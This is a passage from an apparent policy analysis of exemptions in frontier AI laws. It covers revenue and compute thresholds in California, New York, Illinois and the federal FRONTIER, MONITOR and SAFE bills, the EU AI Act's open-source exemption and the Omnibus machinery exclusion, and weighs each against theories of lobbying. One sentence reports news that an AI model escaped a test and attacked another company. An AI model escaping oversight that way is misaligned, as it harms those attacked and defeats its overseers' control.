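| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations and over $500m in annual revenue |
| New York RAISE Act | Over $100m in total computing cost, with a model past 10^26 operations or a distilled one | 10^26 operations and over $500m in annual revenue |
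| Federal draft of June 2026, then FRONTIER Act | Frontier model and over $500m in revenue | 10^26 operations, over $50m in revenue and at least $1bn in AI spending, both over 36 months |

Illinois also adopted the revenue threshold, which exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, but SB 315 requires the annual outside audit that California and New York had dropped. Since the same exemption accompanies an audit in only one of the three states, it is difficult to argue that the exemption determines how strict the rest of the law will be. Events may matter more. California and New York negotiated their laws in 2025, while Illinois legislators voted in spring 2026, soon after Anthropic announced its Mythos model. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) dates a "remarkable shift" in the national debate to that announcement, because of the model's hacking abilities.

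### Congress closes a gap

In early June, days after the Illinois vote, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the first serious federal text. It borrowed the Illinois audit requirement and expanded it. IAPP's *A View from DC* reports that specialised organisations licensed by states would have audited large developers every six months.

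The draft's coverage was narrower than any state's in one respect. It required a company to have $50 million in revenue to count as a frontier developer at all, while the states use revenue only to decide which developers are "large", as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. A laboratory with no sales could therefore have trained a model of any size without any duties under the draft. The threshold for large developers was $500 million, according to Roll Call.

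Seven weeks later the same sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act without that floor. Every developer past 10^26 operations has the basic duties, and the higher tiers depend mainly on spending. The "large" tier also has a $50 million revenue condition, but it is much easier to meet than the old floor because it counts revenue over 36 months, so a company needs to average only about $17 million a year. The totals are also checked on the first day of every month, which prevents a fast-growing company from going most of a year before it is covered, as it can in California.

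The bill's definition of spending resolves part of Appenzeller and Perault's objection to cost tests. It counts what the company and its affiliates paid for development, training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, regardless of accounting treatment, so nobody has to work out what a model "really" cost or what an earlier developer spent. As with compute, counting safety work could give a developer near the threshold a reason to do less of it, though few would do so when the threshold is $1 billion over three years.

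In its post, the Canary Institute credits the bill with closing the loophole. This is mostly right, but a laboratory with no revenue would still fall outside the "large" tier. According to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office, the bill requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, and requires only large developers to report catastrophic risks from internal use. If such a laboratory had released no models, it would therefore have to do little beyond reporting safety incidents, unless the Commerce Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk.

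The institute complained about the gap only two days before the bill appeared, too late to have caused the change, though others may have made the point earlier. The sponsors also had public reasons to act, because news broke that same week that an AI model had escaped a test and attacked another company. The change went against the interests of a few rich laboratories and their investors. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office still described the tiers as a way to match duties to a developer's size, and the bill still spared ordinary start-ups, which was the investors' broader aim.

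Verification companies, which would carry out the FRONTIER Act's continuing assessments, are a newer interest group. In a statement of support carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes this approach, looks forward to "a competitive market of independent verifiers". Organisations that hope to sell assessments have a reason to defend the assessment requirement and to want more developers in the top tier. They are the closest equivalent in AI law to the domestic steel mills that oppose importers' requests for tariff exclusions.

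By early December 2026 there were three federal proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte has not formally joined, keeps private verification and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before a developer could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release and before internal use.

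None of the three would override stronger state laws. The SAFE sponsors published their outline on November 19. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), which announced it, refers to "frontier labs" but gives no compute or revenue figure. SAFE's scope is still wider than MONITOR's in a way that no such figure would show. A licence for release, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, does not cover a model that the developer keeps for its own research, whereas SAFE's tests would. SAFE would also let the government's AI testing centre limit how fast a developer increases the inputs to its models, so the government could restrict compute directly as well as use it to decide whom to regulate.

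SAFE also has a different kind of large exemption, because most of its measures would start 18 months after enactment. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay its biggest problem. The most capable models of that period would reach the public without the required tests, unless the Commerce Secretary used the emergency power to stop a release.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models in 2023. The industry later campaigned against much lighter state bills, which suggests that a company's general statements are an unreliable guide to its interests. A company can support a strict system before its clauses are written, then oppose those clauses once they are drafted.

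### Regulating the company instead of the model

The FRONTIER Act's spending test follows part of Ball and Ramakrishnan's 2025 proposal to regulate developers instead of models, using a criterion such as spending $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Besides concerns about gaming, they also argue that a laboratory's risks come from everything it does, including how it guards its research, what it lets unfinished models do internally, and how it combines several models in one product. A rule triggered by a single training run is poorly suited to these risks. A duty on the company would also still apply if the next important advance did not come from a bigger training run.

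The proposal suits start-ups too, since few can spend $1 billion a year. But a small team that finds a much cheaper training method, or builds a dangerous system on top of an open model, stays outside the rule until it spends that much. A spending threshold can also cover companies that pose no catastrophic risk of the kind these laws address, such as a carmaker that spends over $1 billion developing driving software. The FRONTIER Act avoids covering such companies by also requiring a model above 10^26 operations. It doesn't deal well with dangerous models from small developers, and neither does any threshold in the American laws. The EU's threshold does, on paper, because the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP.

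Revenue is still a useful measure because it is audited, hard to hide and familiar to courts, and it gives some indication of how many people use a company's products. But it would work better as an alternative to the compute threshold than as an additional condition.

### Relief for small mid-caps

Europe also gives relief based on company size, though it has little to do with frontier models. The original AI Act made some duties lighter for small and medium-sized enterprises, which have fewer than 250 employees and either at most €50 million in turnover or at most €43 million in assets. The Digital Omnibus extends much of this relief to "small mid-caps", the next size up.

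The Commission's proposal took its size limit from the Commission's May 2025 recommendation, which covers companies with fewer than 750 employees and either turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. Some accounts give higher limits of 1,000 employees and €200 million, which seem to come from negotiations over a separate package on small mid-caps that covered data protection and other rules.

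The relief consists mainly of simpler technical documentation for high-risk systems and a lower ceiling on fines. For most breaches of the high-risk duties, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company that qualifies for relief, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a company with €100 million in turnover would face at most €3 million instead of €15 million. In the Act as adopted in 2024, a separate article sets the fines for general-purpose models and includes no lower ceiling for such companies. A small company that trained a model past 10^25 FLOP would also still have the full duties for systemic risk.

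### How the predictions fare

The theory of lobbying predicts that exemptions go to groups with large, concentrated savings. American revenue thresholds fit this prediction fairly well. They help very few companies, all backed by investors with lobbyists, and the best-organised of those investors had asked in print for a revenue test. The public justification was relief for thousands of ordinary start-ups, but most of them gained nothing because they train no models with anywhere near 10^26 operations.

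The Commission's priorities explain small mid-cap relief better than lobbying does. The relief spreads modest savings over a large number of companies in every industry, so none of them had much reason to campaign for it. In January 2025, ten months before it proposed the Omnibus, the Commission announced that it would create this category of company and reduce the paperwork these companies face. Because the Commission stated this aim first, the relief is fair evidence for the second prediction, that exemptions go to those whose aims match the government's.

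The 10^25 threshold is more mixed evidence for the second prediction. France and Germany wanted European AI companies to succeed long before 2023, and the first models above the threshold were American. But the two governments failed to prevent binding rules, and the threshold stayed the same when Mistral outgrew it. Perhaps they decided that a delay would help their industries more than a higher threshold, or perhaps Mistral had grown enough to afford compliance.

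Large developers were surprisingly absent from the opposition to the revenue test. They had a financial reason to object, since they would have to publish frameworks while a well-funded competitor below the threshold would not. Yet Anthropic praised the test. A framework may cost a large laboratory too little to be worth contesting the exemption, and a public campaign against start-ups would look bad. Safety groups had fought mainly over the duties, and after the veto of SB 1047 they had reason to accept a narrower law. The test therefore passed without determined opposition, which is consistent with the third prediction.

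The FRONTIER Act is the hardest case for the theory. Safe Superintelligence and its investors had as much to gain from the June draft's revenue floor as anyone could have, and the only opponents on record were policy writers and advocacy groups with no money at stake. Yet the floor was gone within seven weeks. If the news of escaped models was the cause, then legislators thought the exemption more harmful in late July than they had in early June, which is consistent with the theory. But the theory can explain the removal only in light of that news, and would not have predicted it.

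The three state laws also amount to a single case, because New York and Illinois copied California's $500 million revenue threshold. Senator Wiener, who had already seen one bill vetoed, agreed on that figure with Governor Newsom in Sacramento in the summer of 2025. If they had settled on $100 million, the other two states would probably have that number now.

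## Legislative histories of open-source exemptions

A developer of any size can qualify for an open-source exemption, because eligibility depends on how it releases a model. The EU AI Act is the only frontier AI law now in force or due to start in January that has one. Its exemption covers fewer duties than the name suggests, and the public record of its origins only partly fits the theory of lobbying.

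### What the EU Act exempts

The Act distinguishes AI systems, which are finished applications such as hiring tools, from the general-purpose models inside them. Four provisions favour open-source releases.

| Provision | Who benefits | What falls away | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 2(12) | Open-source AI systems | The whole Act | High-risk systems, prohibited uses, and systems with disclosure duties, such as chatbots |
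| Article 25(4) | Suppliers of open-source tools and components for high-risk systems | Written documentation for the system's maker | General-purpose models |
| Article 53(2) | Providers of open-source general-purpose models | Technical documentation for regulators, and information for firms that build on the model | Models with systemic risk |
| Article 54(6) | Providers of such models from outside the EU | Appointing a representative in the EU | Models with systemic risk |

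Article 2(12) of the EU AI Act exempts very little, although it looks like the broadest exemption. It exempts open-source systems except those with significant duties (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). Osborne (2025), in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, points out that this leaves only minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters, which have no duties under the Act anyway.

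The more important exemption, in Article 53(2), frees open-source providers from two duties that most providers of general-purpose models have. One is to keep a technical file on how they trained and tested the model and what their evaluations found, and to give it to regulators on request. The other is to tell firms that build on the model what it can and cannot do. Open-source providers must still publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law, which includes respecting owners' opt-outs from data mining. The Digital Omnibus did not change any of this, according to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 53*.

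The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain why the AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties but not others. A developer that publishes a model's weights, architecture and instructions for use has already been transparent, so the Act drops the transparency duties. It keeps the duties on copyright and training data because publication may reveal little about the data. Publication is a good reason to drop the duty to inform other firms, which can download the model and try it, but a weaker reason to drop the duty to keep documentation for regulators, because nobody can tell from a model's weights which tests the developer ran or what it found.

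The open-source exemption does not cover models that reach 10^25 FLOP or that the Commission otherwise finds to pose systemic risk. The European Commission's *Recital 104* explains that openness alone does not justify excusing a developer whose model presents such a risk. Publishing a model does not fulfill the extra duties that apply to these models, such as evaluation and incident reporting. Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that the Omnibus left those duties unchanged.

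### Which models qualify

The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. They set conditions on the licence, how the developer makes money, and what it publishes.

The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A developer loses the exemption if it limits the model to research, forbids redistribution, or requires companies with many users to get a separate licence. The licence may require others to credit the developer and to share modified versions on the same terms. It may also forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and does not single out particular users.

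Under the guidelines, the developer may not charge for the model, require users to buy support, or offer it only on its own website with advertising. Collecting users' personal data counts as payment unless the data serves only to keep the model secure. But the developer can sell optional services, including a premium version with more features, which allows the common business model of giving away one model and selling a better one. *Recital 103* reads more strictly, because it denies the exemption to components that a developer monetises "through the provision of technical support or other services".

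The published information must cover the model's weights, architecture, capabilities and limitations, and what a firm needs to know to build the model into a product.

Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025, fails the licence test. Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users at that time need separate permission from Meta to use it. Meta also withheld the rights to Llama 4's multimodal models from people and companies based in the EU.

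OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, probably passes. Its Apache 2.0 licence grants all four rights, the download is free, and OpenAI published a description of the architecture. OpenAI reported about 2.1 million chip-hours of training. At the chip speed in the earlier cost example, that is about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold for the top class. The total would be higher if OpenAI had distilled the model from a larger one, because the Commission would also count the larger model's compute.

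Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, is harder to classify. Its licence requires products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name. The guidelines allow a developer to require credit but not to impose restrictions that depend on the number of users. Moonshot could reasonably argue that its condition is only a form of credit.

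Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to DLA Piper. This extension covers Llama 4 and Kimi K2, so even a developer that fails the licence test can have two years without the duties. It does not cover gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released three days after the cutoff.

### Where the exemption came from

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act did not regulate models, so open-source developers had little to be exempted from. The member states' text of late 2022 extended the rules to general-purpose systems, including open-source ones. *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023), by Open Future, a European group that promotes open access to knowledge, points out that neither text had an open-source clause.

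The first exemption appeared in the European Parliament's committee text of May 2023. It covered open-source "AI components" but excluded foundation models, which were subject to a new list of duties. The text was unclear because one article applied those duties to open-source foundation models, while a recital suggested that publishing a component in an open repository did not place it on the market. Stability AI's *Grassroots innovation in open models* criticized the text for putting the wording that helped open-source developers only in the recitals, which are not binding.

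That July, six organisations set out their objections in EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. EleutherAI, a research group, had begun as a collection of volunteers and spent nearly three years without a legal entity. The other signatories were Creative Commons, GitHub, Hugging Face, LAION and Open Future. They explained why volunteers could not meet several of the duties:

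- A quality management system needs dedicated staff who know the law.
- Outside auditors cost money that a volunteer project does not have.
- Only the owner of a computing cluster can accurately measure the energy that a training run uses, and the volunteers usually borrow one.
- A loose group of contributors may have nobody who can keep documents for ten years.

The six organisations proposed two levels of duties. Basic duties on transparency, data governance, technical documentation and risk assessment would apply to every foundation model on the market. The rest would apply only to commercial models or those above some threshold.

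The final Act also has two levels, but it exempts open-source developers from the technical documentation requirement. The six organisations had been willing to accept that requirement and had called detailed documentation necessary for any successful open-source project. Their paper may have persuaded negotiators that open-source developers needed relief, but that would not explain why the relief took this form. Larger interests also wanted an exemption. DIGITALEUROPE (2023), a trade association for the technology industry, called open-source exemptions "essential for innovation" that October.

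### The three governments, Mistral and Aleph Alpha

*An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, a joint paper by the governments of Italy, France and Germany (November 2023), is an even less likely source of the open-source exemption. It never mentions open source. It proposed requiring a model card for every foundation model, with information such as the number of parameters, intended use, limitations and results of tests for bias and security. That is a lighter version of the documentation that open-source developers no longer have to produce. The three governments also opposed a "two-tier approach", and the exemption in the final Act depends on having two tiers.

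Germany, France and Italy had a commercial reason to oppose special treatment for smaller AI companies. Brussels Signal's *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on AI rules* (2023) reports that they worried about a plan to bind only the largest providers, mostly American, because customers might trust smaller European companies less if those companies did not have to follow the same rules. This counts against the view that governments always want exemptions for their national champions.

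Mistral's role in the open-source exemption in Article 53(2) of the EU AI Act is an inference. Mistral released its first model under an open licence in September 2023, its adviser Cédric O campaigned against strict rules, and the French government opposed binding rules for models. Mistral therefore had a motive to seek the exemption and a route to the negotiators, but this does not establish that it asked for the exemption, and the final bargaining took place in private.

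The case is weaker for Aleph Alpha, which sold its main models as closed commercial products in 2023. It would have gained from the self-regulation proposed in the joint paper, but not from an exemption that depended on an open licence.

Mistral's use of the exemption has varied. In February 2024, two months after negotiators reached a deal on the Act, it released its most capable model only as a paid service and announced a partnership with Microsoft. Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, again has an open licence. The model uses 41 billion parameters for each token, so it would pass 10^25 FLOP after about 41 trillion tokens of training. Mistral has not published the number of training tokens, so outsiders cannot tell whether the exemption applies.

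The evidence of influence is clearer on a smaller matter. Osborne credits open-source advocates with a change to the March 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to demonstrate compliance. The draft's documentation form let developers state that they had no acceptable use policy, so a volunteer project would not have to write one.

### The United States

None of the three state frontier laws exempts open-weight models. Volunteer groups do not need an exemption, because a training run of 10^26 operations costs far more than they could raise. Among open-weight developers, the laws affect only wealthy companies, and some of the duties are harder for those companies to perform well. For example, they may never hear about a safety incident involving a downloaded copy.

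The federal bills face the same difficulty. The FRONTIER Act requires a new risk assessment for open release and lets the Commerce Secretary suspend a dangerous model, but an order to the developer would not remove copies that others had already downloaded. The MONITOR Act's licence and the SAFE AI Act's tests would both come before release, when a refusal could still keep the weights private.

Federal policy has mostly favoured open models. In 2024 a Commerce Department agency advised the government to monitor open models for risks but not restrict them, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged companies to release them. This policy came under pressure in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled those of Anthropic and OpenAI. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions on foreign developers that copied American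 models through distillation, and some officials reportedly considered banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

More than 250 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and Mistral, signed an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to pay for shared computing and data. They did not ask for an exemption from safety laws, although the FRONTIER Act had been introduced the day before.

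Start-ups again made the most sympathetic case against a ban on open-weights models. Harry Godfrey of the Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 start-ups, said a ban would be "an existential threat to hundreds of companies" (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026, *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models*).

### A Chinese draft

Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have proposed a different kind of exemption in a model AI law, which is not a government bill. The 2024 version would exempt people from legal liability if they give away open-source components and publicly explain the functions and risks. A developer that gives away a complete AI system could have its liability reduced or waived if it could prove that it had taken safety measures and had a compliance system that met national standards.

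The EU exempts developers from paperwork because they have published the model. The Chinese scholars would protect developers from liability, which could benefit them far more, but developers of complete systems would have to do safety work in return. A volunteer group might find that condition as hard to meet as the duties EleutherAI objected to.

### Arguments for and against

Researchers benefit from models they can inspect. EleutherAI released 16 language models, each with 154 versions saved during training, so that others could study how a model's behaviour develops. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026) that losing access to Chinese open models would be a "big problem for doing research". The benefit to research is a strong argument against a ban but a weaker one for the exemption in Article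 53(2), because researchers can use a model just as freely if its developer has to write a technical file.

The argument from competition is similar. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025) argues that large companies can assign dozens of lawyers to rules on model development and start-ups cannot. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) compares open models to Linux, the free operating system on which much of the internet runs, and predicts that developers will build on Chinese models if the United States restricts its own. Fixed costs fall hardest on small firms, but that justifies relief for small firms whatever licence they use, whereas an open-source exemption also helps large firms such as OpenAI.

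Supporters say openness lets outsiders find faults. EleutherAI's paper gives the example of Lensa, an app that turned photographs of women into sexualised images. A reporter was able to trace the problem to particular pictures in the training data because LAION had published the dataset behind the app's image model. But a developer can qualify for the EU exemption without publishing its dataset, so the example supports a stricter condition than the one in the Act.

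The best argument for an open-source exemption is that volunteers cannot carry out the duties, so imposing them would protect no one. This concern is also the easiest to address without such an exemption. A compute threshold can exempt volunteers, as it does in the American laws, and a public fund could pay for their audits.

The main argument against the exemption is that a developer cannot recall released weights, and other people can remove the safeguards. The signatories of the July letter accept that developers lose control of released weights, but reply that defenders need capable models too and that closed models can also fail or leak. Whether attackers or defenders gain more is a factual question, and the answer may differ between cyberattacks and biological weapons. Because a release is irreversible, testing beforehand matters more for an open model than for a closed one. Dropping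 the duty to document tests is therefore hardest to defend for the more capable models below 10^25 FLOP.

### Anthropic's position

Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in *Our position on open-weights models* that the company had never advocated a ban on such models. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition. He argued instead for tighter controls on chip exports to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, because an attacker with a capable model might create a dangerous virus long before anyone could deploy a vaccine.

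Amodei spoke well of proposals that leave out less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. This approach sets a threshold but has no open-source exemption.

Critics point to Anthropic's interests. The company has released no open-weight models, and Masnick says its proposals would remove what makes them useful. He also rejects the idea that distillation is theft, because AI companies trained on other people's work. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called a testing agency "a DMV for AI", after the offices that issue American driving licences. He predicted long queues and an advantage for China, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* considers the position defensible in principle but notes that it suits a rich frontier company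 well.

Testing could burden open models more than closed ones even if the same rule applied to both. If testers examined what a model could do with its safeguards removed, a closed model might pass because its developer controls access, while an equally capable open one failed. Amodei would accept this result if the tests supported it. Anthropic would still gain from it as a competitor, so its motive is hard to infer from the proposal. The design of the tests matters more than the motive. Independent testers with published criteria and a fast timetable would address much of what Sacks fears and leave Anthropic less room to benefit unfairly.

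### Concentrated savings or merit

The theory predicts that exemptions go to groups with large, concentrated savings, even when the public case for them is about groups that would save little. The EU campaign seemed to fit this prediction at first. GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* argued on behalf of individual developers and non-profit researchers, but Microsoft owns GitHub. Companies such as Meta and Mistral released the most capable open models and had the most expensive duties to avoid.

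Yet these companies did not get an exemption from the systemic-risk duties, which would have saved them the most. Meta's licence also disqualifies Llama 4 from the smaller exemption, though that exemption is worth little to a large company. DIGITALEUROPE (2023) cited Commission data suggesting that a business with 50 employees could spend well over €300,000 to put one AI product on the market under the Act. Technical documentation for a model should cost less, and even the full amount would hardly affect Meta's budget, though it could end a volunteer project. The benefits therefore go mainly to small developers, and to large ones willing to give up control over how others use their models.

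Most of the exemption's limits also follow from its stated purpose. Legislators removed only the duties that publication partly replaces, and they denied the exemption to developers that charge for the model. A company writing the clause for its own benefit would probably have left out the restriction on charging.

Publishing a model does not replace a record of safety tests or a summary of training data, but the EU AI Act exempts open-source developers from keeping the technical file that records the tests and still requires the summary. Publishers and record companies wanted to know what developers had trained on, and they had lobbyists in Brussels. The people who would benefit from a record of safety tests had no comparable industry to lobby for them. This supports the prediction that exemptions go where there is no opposing lobby, though negotiators may have thought that models below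 10^25 FLOP were too weak for the tests to matter.

The American campaign is a poor test of either explanation, because the signatories of the July letter were resisting a ban. The number of signatories is also weak evidence of what regulation would cost them, because signing a letter is nearly free, while expensive lobbying can credibly signal a high cost. Chipmakers and cloud companies had reason to sign even if they never release a model, since every firm that runs an open model needs computing power. OpenAI also signed, though Axios had reported two days before the letter's date that the company was warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI could consistently oppose a ban and still want those models tested.

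## Legislative histories of sectoral and national-security exclusions

A sectoral exclusion depends on which product contains an AI system or who uses the system. The Digital Omnibus on AI provides the best evidence on how industries win such exclusions. Several industries wanted the same relief from the same legislators within a few months, and only machine builders got it. Comparisons across countries or decades would be less informative because the politics would differ as well as the industries.

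### AI inside regulated products

Annex I of the EU AI Act lists the EU's product safety laws. An AI system in a product covered by one of these laws is high-risk if it is a safety component of the product, or the product itself, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. A camera system that stops a saw when a hand comes near the blade, for example, is a safety component.

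The annex has two parts. Section A originally listed twelve sectors, including machinery, toys, lifts, watercraft, radio equipment and medical devices. The Act's high-risk duties apply to these sectors directly, so a manufacturer must manage risks, check its training data, keep logs, make human oversight possible, and test the system for accuracy and security. Section B lists cars, aircraft, trains and ships, among others. Their manufacturers do not have to follow the high-risk duties until the EU writes similar requirements into each sector's own law, which is expected to happen "in due course", according to the Act's recitals. Moving a sector from Section A to Section B therefore means that its manufacturers' duties no longer have a fixed start date and depend on requirements the EU has yet to write.

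Under the second condition, changes in product law can alter the AI Act's reach. IndustriAll Europe, a federation of trade unions, complains that negotiators on the 2023 Machinery Regulation cut the categories of machinery that need an outside assessment from 25 to six. The cut affected AI less than other machinery because two of the six remaining categories cover safety components and machines that rely on self-evolving machine learning for safety.

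### From guidelines to an exclusion

The European Commission's proposal of November 2025, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, did not change how the AI Act treats machinery. The Commission promised only guidelines on how the Act and the Machinery Regulation fit together. The proposal's main measure was to postpone the high-risk duties until technical standards were ready. The Commission estimated that the whole proposal would save businesses and public bodies €297 million to €433 million. It did not carry out a full impact assessment because it considered the changes technical and thought they did not affect the Act's scope.

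Parliament's negotiating mandate went much further and would have moved every Section A sector out of the Act's direct reach. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) dates the mandate to March 26. In *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, Laura Caroli (2026), who helped negotiate the original Act, explains that Parliament argued these industries were already heavily regulated and that a second layer would duplicate existing regulation. The Commission would have added AI requirements to the product laws at an unspecified later date.

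Most member states had little sympathy for this, and the Commission firmly opposed it at first. On April 28, talks between Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, collapsed after 12 hours. Casovan's *Notes from the AI Governance Center* reports that the two sides had already agreed on new start dates but not on the product sectors. Without a deal, the first high-risk duties would have started on August 2, before the standards existed. IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of Parliament, said companies that had done their homework now faced "regulatory chaos".

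Germany changed the Council's position. Bracy reports in *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* that Chancellor Friedrich Merz had promised German chief executives in April that he would try to free industrial AI from a "regulatory straightjacket". Caroli reports that Merz personally lobbied other governments and the Commission, against the wishes of his coalition partner, and that France and Italy came to support him. The negotiators agreed at 4:30 a.m. on May 7 to move only machinery to Section B.

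The change came so late that a working draft dated the following evening, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, still named only the AI Act and an aviation law as the regulations it would amend. The final title adds the Machinery Regulation. *AI Omnibus deal lawmakers should reject a rollback of AI safeguards*, a joint statement by Amnesty International and eight other organisations, urged Parliament and the Council to reject the deal. Parliament adopted it on June 16 and the Council on June 29. It entered into force on July 27, six days before the original deadline.

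### Who asked and what they received

The technology association DIGITALEUROPE led a letter from more than 50 European and national associations that called for the machinery exclusion, among other changes. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) welcomed the result but complained that medical devices had been "left behind", even though the Commission had proposed in December 2025 to deal with their overlapping duties. Toys and lifts had no such prominent advocate. Caroli mentions toys only in a longer list. Markeviciute's *Imperfect AI Omnibus arrives. All eyes turn to Digital Omnibus* does the same, and also lists lifts.

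On the other side, industriAll Europe's *Urgent concerns regarding the Digital AI Omnibus* (2026) objected to moving any sector. The letter, sent the day before the deal on behalf of seven million workers, focused on machinery and protective equipment. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, and Germany's TÜV Association, whose members test and certify products, also opposed the machinery exclusion. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, reports that the TÜV Association warned the exclusion would fragment the rules and slow work on standards. More than 40 civil society groups had written to Parliament in April about the wider package, and The Next Web (2026) lists medical AI among their concerns.

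| Sector | Who wanted it out of the Act's direct reach | Who objected | What it received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery | Parliament; Germany, later France and Italy; industry associations | Unions; BEUC; TÜV Association; at first the Council and Commission | Exclusion from the Act's direct duties; replacement requirements due by August 2028 |
| Medical devices | Parliament; DIGITALEUROPE | Council; unions; civil society groups | Duties from August 2028; possible limits on overlapping duties; simpler approval of the bodies that assess devices |
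| Toys | Parliament | Council; unions | Duties from August 2028; possible limits on overlapping duties |
| Lifts | Parliament | Council; unions | Duties from August 2028; possible limits on overlapping duties |

The "possible limits" come from a new clause, Article 2(13). By August 2027 the Commission must identify duties in the AI Act that a product law already matches or exceeds. It may then limit those duties for the products that law covers, provided the Act's overall level of protection does not fall. Neither the Commission's proposal nor either side's mandate contained the recital that explains this mechanism, so the mechanism looks like a concession that the negotiators devised for the eleven sectors that stayed.

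BEUC sees the clause as a back door through which the Commission could exempt more systems without new legislation, according to *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* (Köver, 2026). The final text gives some protection against this because the Omnibus provides for delegated acts, which Parliament or the Council can block within three months, and not "implementing acts", as some summaries call them. Parliament is unlikely to block a broad exemption, since it originally wanted all twelve sectors out, so the Council is the more likely check.

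These decisions will be a good test of the prediction that connections matter most where officials have unsupervised discretion. Officials must judge whether two laws offer "equivalent" protection, and eleven industries have a reason to influence that judgement.

### Why machinery won

Machine builders did not obviously have more to gain than medical device makers. DIGITALEUROPE claims that the exclusion saves a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer up to €600,000 in its first year. That figure comes from a study by the German AI Association and the policy institute of a venture capital firm, and much of the cost may return when the replacement requirements arrive. DIGITALEUROPE also makes the same complaint about duplication in medical devices, where it says 95 percent of companies are small or medium-sized. Manufacturers' declared lobbying costs cover all subjects together, so they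 do not show which group had more to gain either.

Support from a large government is a better explanation. Germany and Italy are the EU's biggest machine builders, and Olson's theory predicts that industries with most of their firms in one region organise more easily. Merz also stated his aim before the deal, so the case is fair evidence for the second prediction, that exemptions go to those whose aims match the government's. But he spoke of industrial AI in general, and industry had already lobbied for months, so his speech may reflect that lobbying rather than an aim he held independently.

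The machinery exclusion counts against the prediction that exemptions go where there is no opposing lobby. Of the four sectors, machinery had the most specific and best-organised opposition, yet it was the only one excluded. The unions may have concentrated on machinery because they could see that its exclusion was likely to succeed. In their letter, they asked for a binding guarantee that protection would not fall, and they got part of this, since the Omnibus requires the replacement rules to be "consistent" with the AI Act's level of protection.

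Opponents did better on a smaller item. The Commission had proposed to let companies skip registering certain systems that they had judged not to be high-risk. Lewis Silkin, another law firm, notes that negotiators dropped this proposal, and BEUC welcomed the register's return. Registration costs little, so companies had much less reason to fight for the change.

Legislators may also have thought that faulty industrial robots would do less harm, since they mostly endanger adults at work, while faulty medical devices and toys endanger patients and children. Medical devices could also still get relief through the Commission's December proposal, which remained open. Both reasons are guesses, because nobody in the negotiations appears to have given either one publicly.

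There is stronger evidence that the deal required the exclusion. The talks failed when the Council refused to move any sector and succeeded nine days later when it agreed to move one. The exclusion resembles those in Grossman and Helpman's trade agreements, except that the rest of this agreement also mostly relaxed requirements, with later start dates, a softer duty to train staff about AI, and lighter paperwork for small mid-caps. Parliament's left did obtain a ban on AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent. Caroli writes that the left used its political influence on that ban and relied on the Council to protect the product rules.

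### A narrower "safety component"

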